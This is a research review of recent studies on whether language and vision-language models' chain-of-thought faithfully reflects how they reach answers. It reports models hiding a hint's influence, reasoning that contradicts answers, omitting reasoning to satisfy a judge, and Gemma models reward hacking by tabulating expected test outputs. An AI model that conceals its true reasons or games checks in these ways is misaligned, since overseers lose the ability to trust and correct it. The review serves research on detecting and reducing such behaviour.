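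Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on spatial, counting and geometry questions, rewarding correct answers in the right format. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning. The researchers call this match faithfulness, but say it doesn't test whether the reasoning reflects the model's internal process.

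Accuracy rose during training, but agreement between reasoning and answers generally declined. To test robustness, the researchers added a false caption to the prompt or started the model's reasoning with a false statement. Training on both true and false captions and reasoning made the model much more robust to false captions but helped less with false reasoning. It did not stop the decline in agreement. Results varied a lot between training runs, sometimes more than between training datasets, so the general pattern is better supported than any ranking of the datasets.

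Robustness could conflict with agreement between reasoning and answer. Among five existing open models built on the same Qwen model, those that best resisted the false reasoning also contradicted their own reasoning most often. A model can resist by answering correctly from the image while leaving the false statement in its text, which makes its explanation false.

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of disagreement in about 719,000 responses collected while training four Qwen models. It persisted throughout training and often grew. When the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the answer was more often the correct one. This suggests that the models had learned to reach correct answers in ways not described in their reasoning.

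### Rewarding agreement

Zhao and colleagues then changed the reward so that a correct answer counted only if it matched the reasoning. This kept answers and reasoning aligned, but the model relied too heavily on misleading text. When they also added captions and prepared reasoning to the training data, training became unstable and often collapsed.

In one example, the image showed carrot sticks, but a false caption called them celery sticks. The model trained with both changes copied the caption's claim into its reasoning and answered "celery sticks". The model trained without the agreement reward described the image for itself and answered correctly. The copied reasoning matches the answer, but it presents the claim as a fact about the image and doesn't mention the caption.

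The model can earn more reward by copying the added captions and reasoning than by answering from the image. Half of the added captions and reasoning were true, so copying them earned full reward about half the time. If the model would otherwise answer 60% of these questions correctly from the image, but write matching reasoning for only 70% of those correct answers, it would earn full reward 42% of the time.

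Another weakness was that the judge's instructions in the main tests counted a response with no reasoning as consistent. If the reward used the same rule, a model could satisfy it by leaving out its reasoning. In another example, the collapsed model replied to a yes-or-no question about where someone was standing by writing only that the answer was "right".

Cao and colleagues had more success with a separate reward for agreement, scored by a small classifier. The table shows how this reward changed the responses of a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of visual puzzles.

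| Response | Ordinary training | With the agreement reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning matches a correct answer | 62.6% | 73.6% |
| Reasoning matches a wrong answer | 21.0% | 22.7% |
| Reasoning contradicts a correct answer | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning contradicts a wrong answer | 3.6% | 1.0% |

Contradictions became much rarer, but total accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. Mainly, more of the correct answers came with matching reasoning. The model may have started to derive its answers from the reasoning, or it may have reached them as before and learned to write reasoning that fits. These figures are compatible with either explanation, though Cao and colleagues take the results as evidence of more faithful reasoning.

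A stricter reward for agreement can also reduce accuracy. When Cao and colleagues replaced their classifier with GPT-4o-mini on a spatial task, contradictions fell from 7.4% to 6.0% of responses, but accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 75.3%, and more responses were consistent and wrong.

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) uses a more demanding check. It keeps the model's reasoning, shuffles the answer options, and rewards the model for choosing the same correct option again. A model that had only settled on the letter B would fail, but one that gets the answer directly from the image would pass even if its reasoning contributed nothing.

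### A model that skips its own steps

It is easier to see whether a model uses its reasoning when the task has only one step. In February 2026, Wang, Alazali and Zhong, in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small language models from scratch on chains such as

$$2\times 9-19\;\rightarrow\;18-19\;\rightarrow\;96$$

The first expression is the prompt, the second is the reasoning and the last number is the answer. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, and −1 becomes 96.

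They define faithful reasoning in two ways. The consistency definition requires the model to write the correct step and the correct answer for every prompt. The intervention definition requires it to write the correct step and to base its answer only on that step, even if someone changes the step.

Consider two models that both write the chain above. One calculates 18 − 19 from its written step. The other calculates 2 × 9 − 19 directly from the prompt and ignores the step. If both are equally reliable on all other prompts, both pass the consistency test. Now replace the 18 in the written step with 50:

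| | Original step: 18 − 19 | Changed step: 50 − 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that uses its step | 96 | 31 |
| Model that skips its step | 96 | 96 |

The model that skips its step fails the intervention test, even though everything it wrote without intervention was correct. Sampling more chains wouldn't reveal the skipped step, because the chains would all agree.

To find out when models learn to skip steps, Wang and colleagues put random errors into the training data. The models used the written steps when these had few errors, but increasingly ignored them above a certain error rate. Ignoring error-prone steps can make a model's answers more accurate. If 10% of the steps and 1% of the prompts contain an error, a model that relies on the step is right about 90% of the time, while one that relies on the prompt is right about 99%.

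With these error rates, the model first learned to use the step and later switched to the prompt. In between, its answer depended on both, and when they implied different answers, it spread its prediction almost evenly over all 97 numbers.

The results without any errors are more relevant to consistency constraints. Using the step and skipping it then fit the training data equally well, so consistency did not favor either. The models learned to use the step, probably because it requires one operation instead of two. When the prompt was harder, with three operations, it took more errors before the models began to skip the step. When Wang and colleagues put the easier expression first and the harder one second, the model still relied on the easier one, ignoring the expression closest to the answer. The preference for simple calculations that had produced faithful reasoning therefore produced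 unfaithful reasoning in this arrangement.

In these experiments, both kinds of test detected skipping at about the same error rate. The researchers sampled the models' output, so models trained on faulty steps sometimes wrote faulty steps, and a correct answer after a wrong step was evidence of skipping. A model that always wrote correct steps would not produce this evidence.

The models had only three layers in most tests, wrote one step and did not go through reinforcement learning, so the error rates don't apply to large language models. But large models can also write steps that their answers don't depend on. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on classifying 100 short texts as positive or negative, and found that only about 14% of its written steps were necessary for its answer. When asked to explain why each step mattered, the model wrote more steps,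 but the necessary share rose by only about one percentage point.

### What failed and passed checks mean

When an answer contradicts the reasoning before it, the stated conclusion probably did not determine the answer. This is good evidence that the explanation is unfaithful in at least that respect, unless the judge misread the text or the model miswrote its answer. Such errors matter when agreement is used as a reward. Cao and colleagues' classifier was right 87% of the time overall, but only 81% on maths problems.

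Disagreement between samples is much weaker evidence of unfaithfulness. Random sampling can cause a model to reason differently each time, and each chain may be an accurate account of the reasoning behind its own answer. A chain that loses the majority vote may even be the most informative, for instance if only that chain mentions the professor's remark.

Passing both checks doesn't rule out the possibility, raised by Parcalabescu and Frank, that an answer and its explanation come from separate processes that happen to agree. A caption or remark may also have shaped both the answer and the explanation. To find out, researchers need to change the reasoning or the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

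## Explanations trained to predict behaviour on changed inputs

Changing a prompt and checking the model's answer can be used to train explanations as well as test them. The trainer asks what a reader of the explanation would expect the model to do on the changed prompt, then runs the model on that prompt. The reward depends on whether the expectation was right, not on whether the explanation agrees with another one.

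A constant explanation scores poorly under such a reward. Suppose a professor's hint decides a model's answer to 30 of 100 questions and makes no difference to the other 70. If the explanation is the same every time, it can't help a reader tell the two groups apart. Unless the questions themselves show which group they belong to, the reader does best by predicting that removing the hint never changes the answer, which is right 70% of the time. With explanations that accurately report the hint's influence, the reader could be right 100% of the time.

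The 70% also shows why the raw score can mislead. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a predictor forecast a model's answer to a new question without the explanation and then with it, and scores only the difference. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same comparison and notes that the difference can be negative if an explanation misleads the predictor.

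### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this test into a training method, CST. Its main version works like this:

1. Take a multiple-choice question with two options and add a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of them. This is the original question. The changed question is the same one without the cue.
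2. Run the model on both questions and save its chain-of-thought for the original.
3. Show a second language model, the simulator, everything except the model's answer to the changed question, and have it predict that answer. If the prediction is right, count the chain-of-thought as faithful.
4. Have an untrained copy of the model rewrite each chain-of-thought that failed, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
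5. Fine-tune the model towards the texts that passed and away from those that failed. Repeat the whole process for up to six rounds.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the loss in the last step is

$$L=-R\,\log p_\theta(r^+,y^+\mid x)\;-\;0.4\,R\,\log\big(1-p_\theta(r^-,y^-\mid x)\big)$$

where r⁺ and y⁺ are a faithful chain-of-thought and its answer, and r⁻ and y⁻ an unfaithful one and its answer. The weight R depends on a second simulator that sees the model's answer but not its reasoning. R is 5 when reading the reasoning turned a wrong prediction into a right one, or a right one into a wrong one.

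If the cue changed the answer, the rewritten text begins with an argument for the answer the model gives without the cue, followed by a statement that the model is switching because of the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b noted this opinion, called the act minor and answered no. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and again answered no. Like verbalization fine-tuning, CST therefore makes the model disclose the cue's influence without removing that influence.

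Hase and Potts score the result by how well the simulator detects that a cue changed the answer. The score is the geometric mean of the share of real influences it catches and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly clears, so a simulator that always or never reported an influence would score zero. On four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law, gpt-oss-120b's score rose by 31 to 48 points out of 100. On the logic questions, the share of influences caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. (These figures imply a gain of more than 55 points, which is above the reported range.) The simulator that saw only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the reasoning text.

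Earlier training methods mostly improved the measure they trained on. CST's gains carried over to six kinds of cue that Hase and Potts kept out of training, such as a user who claims to have learned the answer at school. On these, the score of the largest Qwen3 model rose from 35 to 70, and that of the smallest from 35 to 61. The gains also carried over to new subjects when they trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on MMLU alone:

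| Questions | Score before CST | Score after CST |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, as in training | 51 | 79 |
| School science (ARC) | 55 | 90 |
| Everyday ethics | 36 | 64 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 25 | 72 |

Just describing the test to the largest Qwen3 model raised its score by 11 points, while CST raised it by 36. Reinforcement learning on the same reward, but without rewriting, took over ten hours to reach the score that CST reached in two, and it did worse on unseen cues.

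### Where the simulation reward fails

CST barely worked for cues that argue against an option, such as a planted comment marking it as incorrect. Training on such cues raised the score only from 53 to 57, although the model fitted its training examples perfectly. A general ability to report what affected an answer should not depend so much on whether a cue argues for or against an option, so the model may instead have learned to recognize suggestions and describe itself as deferring to them.

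Hase and Potts also tried broader changes, in which a language model wrote a related question, for example asking for the least of something instead of the most. They kept only questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator had to rely on the reasoning. The gains were about two points. On the logic questions, reading the chain-of-thought improved the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 points before training and 2.4 points afterwards. On two other sets, accuracy rose only because the model's answers had become easier to predict, and on MMLU it fell slightly. Training on either cues or these broader changes did not help with the other.

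A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They moved the cue into the changed question, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. An explanation can't cover every possible change, so the model had to guess which cue to discuss. A remark about a planted comment doesn't help if the cue turns out to be a professor.

The reward also doesn't require an explanation to give the right cause, only the right prediction. When there are two options, a chain-of-thought that reveals which answer the model would otherwise have given can earn the reward even if its stated reason for switching is false. In the cue experiments, the rewriting instructions supply the true reason because the researchers planted the cue, but nobody knows the reason in advance for the broader changes.

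CST can also change the model's behaviour. Reading the reasoning usually helps the simulator only when a cue has changed the answer, so examples with a high R tend to be ones in which the model followed the cue. Hase and Potts found that a weight above 5 can make the model follow cues more often, and a lower weight can make it follow them less often.

### Routing the answer through the reasoning

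*Faithfulness as Information Flow*, published in May 2026, needs no simulator. It aims to make the information that determines the answer pass through the chain-of-thought. With P for the prompt, C for the chain-of-thought and A for the answer, it sets three requirements:

$$H(A\mid C)\ \text{is low},\qquad I(P;A\mid C)\approx 0,\qquad A\ \text{depends causally on}\ C$$

H(A|C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the chain-of-thought, as estimated by a separate language model. I(P;A|C) is how much the prompt adds to what the chain-of-thought already reveals about the answer.

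Exact versions of the last two are expensive to compute, so the researchers use gradients. Let gₜ be the length of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to token t, a measure of how much a tiny change to that token would affect the answer. Then

$$\text{direct}=\frac{\sum_{t\in P} g_t}{\sum_t g_t},\qquad \text{through the text}=\frac{\sum_{t\in C} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

If the lengths add up to 2 for the prompt, 6 for the chain-of-thought and 2 for the answer, the shares are 0.2 and 0.6.

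To validate these measures, the researchers compared two models on hard science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures correctly ranked Qwen higher, but a third measure, based on hiding the chain-of-thought from the model, ranked DeepSeek higher. Because the test included only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time.

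The training keeps the rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning but changes how they update the model's weights. The most reliable of its four versions, CoT Gradient, lets only the chain-of-thought tokens contribute directly to the weight updates. Two others block attention from the answer to the prompt, one throughout the update and the other only in the backward pass that computes gradients. The fourth disturbs the model's representation of the prompt so that the model gains less by relying on it.

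The clearest results come from repairing faulty code. Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters earned reward for passing tests they could see, and soon learned to write a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. The 4-billion-parameter models passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the reasoning contained generic remarks about debugging and almost never included the table. Models trained with CoT Gradient still cheated, but the table usually appeared in their reasoning, so a reader could see the cheating.

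In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. The model was about equally likely to follow the hints after CoT Gradient as after ordinary training. During ordinary training, it became less likely to mention the hints it followed, while with CoT Gradient explicit mentions held steady.

In a third experiment, on arithmetic, the hints were right 75% of the time, and all four versions increased mentions of them. That measure is weak because it counts any chain-of-thought that contains the hinted number. A model that worked out the right answer itself would often write that number.

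The requirements have a more basic gap. By the definition of mutual information,

$$I(P;A\mid C)=H(A\mid C)-H(A\mid P,C)\le H(A\mid C)$$

so if the chain-of-thought settles the answer, the second requirement holds automatically. Suppose a professor's hint leads a model to invent an argument for 42, and the model then copies 42 from its own text. The text settles the answer, leaves the prompt nothing to add, and causes the answer, so it meets all three requirements. Yet it hides the hint, as some of the texts in Zaman and Srivastava's mediation tests did.

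### Models that predict interventions on themselves

Pres and colleagues want to train models to describe their own behaviour. A description may state a general property, such as the kinds of request the model refuses, or cover one specific change. In their most demanding example, the change is made inside the model, by activation patching. Given "Paris is the capital of", the model continues with "France". Researchers then replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the output becomes "Italy". The model's description counts as consistent if it explains how the output changed.

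Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) had already run such an experiment in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They patched Qwen3-8B many times and trained a copy of it to predict whether each patch would change the output, and to what. They also trained a copy to predict the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

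| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

A model cannot do well here by always giving the same answer, because Li and colleagues balanced the data so that about half of the interventions changed the output. The untrained model still almost always gave the same answer, predicting that the hint would matter in only 8.6% of cases.

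Since the original model stays fixed, these gains can't come from making that model easier to explain. The explanations of it became more accurate, which few methods in this area can show. However, the trained copy describes the original and not itself. It also answers only the kind of question the researchers posed, so someone who never asked about a hint would learn nothing about it.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained models on their own behaviour with reinforcement learning. They first taught a model to simulate 100 coins with different biases. For half of the coins, the model saw only sequences of flips and never the bias. They then rewarded it for stating a bias b that made its own flips likely. For h heads in n flips, the reward is

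$$h\log b+(n-h)\log(1-b)$$

which is highest when b equals the share of heads. After seven heads in ten flips, reporting 0.7 scores −6.11, while reporting 0.5 for every coin would score −6.93. On ten coins left out of this training, the fit between reported biases and the model's own flips (R²) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the true biases of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

The second experiment used rules in ordinary language. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described how it handled a type of request, such as one that encourages discrimination, and a jury of language models judged whether its responses fitted the description. One version of the training changed only the descriptions. Google's Gemini then wrote requests that the model should refuse according to the descriptions. The model refused 36% of these before training and 92% afterwards, and still complied with nearly all the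 requests that its description allowed.

A second version changed only the behaviour. This made the model safer, cutting the success rate of attacks on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%. The jury also found its responses more consistent with its rules. But when Gemini tried to predict refusals on 400 borderline requests, the rules made its predictions worse. Pres and colleagues measure this as the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible:

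$$\frac{\text{accuracy with the rule}-\text{accuracy without it}}{1-\text{accuracy without it}}$$

The result was −0.09 before training, 0.81 after changing the descriptions and −0.29 after changing the behaviour. If Gemini were right 80% of the time without a rule, these results would mean it was right 78%, 96% and 74% of the time with one. A judge can therefore rate a model's behaviour as more consistent with its explanation even though the explanation has become less useful for predicting that behaviour.

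Early attempts at this experiment also produced near-constant explanations, with the model often reporting "be safe" as its principle for every situation. The jury could accept this because almost any response fits some idea of safety. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues required each rule to state what the model would refuse, what it would provide and under which conditions. They also chose jurors with conflicting ethical outlooks, who would disagree about a vague rule.

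These measures don't help if the data can't be used to test the rule. Qwen3-8B refused so few of the training requests that they gave little evidence of what it would refuse, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one. Pres and colleagues conclude that the training data must include enough cases on both sides of a rule's boundary.

### Telling the reward model what caused the answer

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores responses in place of human judges. It receives only the text, so it can't detect whether an explanation left out a cause. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave a Llama model maths problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. They sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose from 75.2% with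 a single response to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

Their remedy is to check first whether the solution affected the answer. They replace the solution with one to an unrelated problem and run the model again. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the original response saying that the model used the book, and the reward model scores the longer text. A stricter version adds the sentence only if the model was right with the solution and wrong without it, which requires knowing the correct answer. They also tried both versions on a task where the model chooses "his" or "her" for a person with a stereotyped job. There, the check replaces the job with a neutral word such as "person".

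The table shows the share of responses in which the cue led to the correct or stereotyped answer and the chain of thought didn't mention the cue's influence. The responses were generated after training with the larger of two reward models.

| Training | Maths book | Stereotyped jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| Admission added whenever the answer changed | 28.3% | 10.7% |
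| Admission added in the stricter version | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The method clearly helped with stereotypes but made little difference in maths. Some answers change between runs by chance, so the looser version will sometimes add a false admission.

The incentive is also indirect. Ferreira and colleagues add the sentence whether or not the response already admits using the cue, so the model no longer benefits from concealment but gets no extra reward for honesty. Its surest way to avoid the penalty is to stop using the cue. Admissions did usually become more common, but the table's figures can fall either because the model admits using the cue more often or because it uses the cue less.

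### When two features almost always agree

In each of these experiments, the researchers knew which feature to change. A hypothetical lender illustrates what can happen when they don't. Its model ignores income, approving applicants from area A and refusing those from area B, but the explanation gives high or low income as the reason. Half of the applicants live in each area, and 98% of all applicants either live in A and have high incomes or live in B and have low incomes.

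A simulator that follows the explanation predicts each decision from income. The table compares its accuracy with that of a simulator that predicts from the postcode, which the model actually uses.

| Changed application | Explanation names income | Explanation names postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Another applicant, drawn at random | 98% | 100% |
| Same income, postcode in the other area | 2% | 100% |
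| Same postcode, income switched between high and low | 2% | 100% |

With natural changes, the false explanation predicts the model's decisions almost as well as the true one. It would make no mistakes in 36% of tests on 50 other applicants. CST would count about 98% of these false explanations as faithful and train the model to write more like them. But a refused applicant who believes one may spend a year earning more and be refused again.

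The remedy is to include test cases that change the postcode and keep the income, or the reverse. If a share q of the test cases separate the two features, the false explanation is right in 1 − q of them, so the reward for naming the true feature is larger by q than the reward for naming the false one. Drawing applicants at random gives a q of 0.02. Building half of the cases to separate the two features raises q to 0.5. Larger samples of ordinary applicants would measure the gap in reward more precisely but would not widen it.

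Someone still has to think of testing the postcode, and nothing in the explanation suggests that it matters. Testing every recorded feature one at a time would expose this model, but not one that approves applicants when either the postcode or the telephone code points to area A. Changing only the postcode of an applicant from A would leave that model's decision the same, wrongly suggesting that the postcode doesn't matter. With 20 features there are 190 pairs to test, and testing larger groups quickly becomes impractical.

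Researchers who patch activations must still choose which two applications to compare. If the applications differ in both income and postcode, a patch that reverses the decision may have carried over information about either one.
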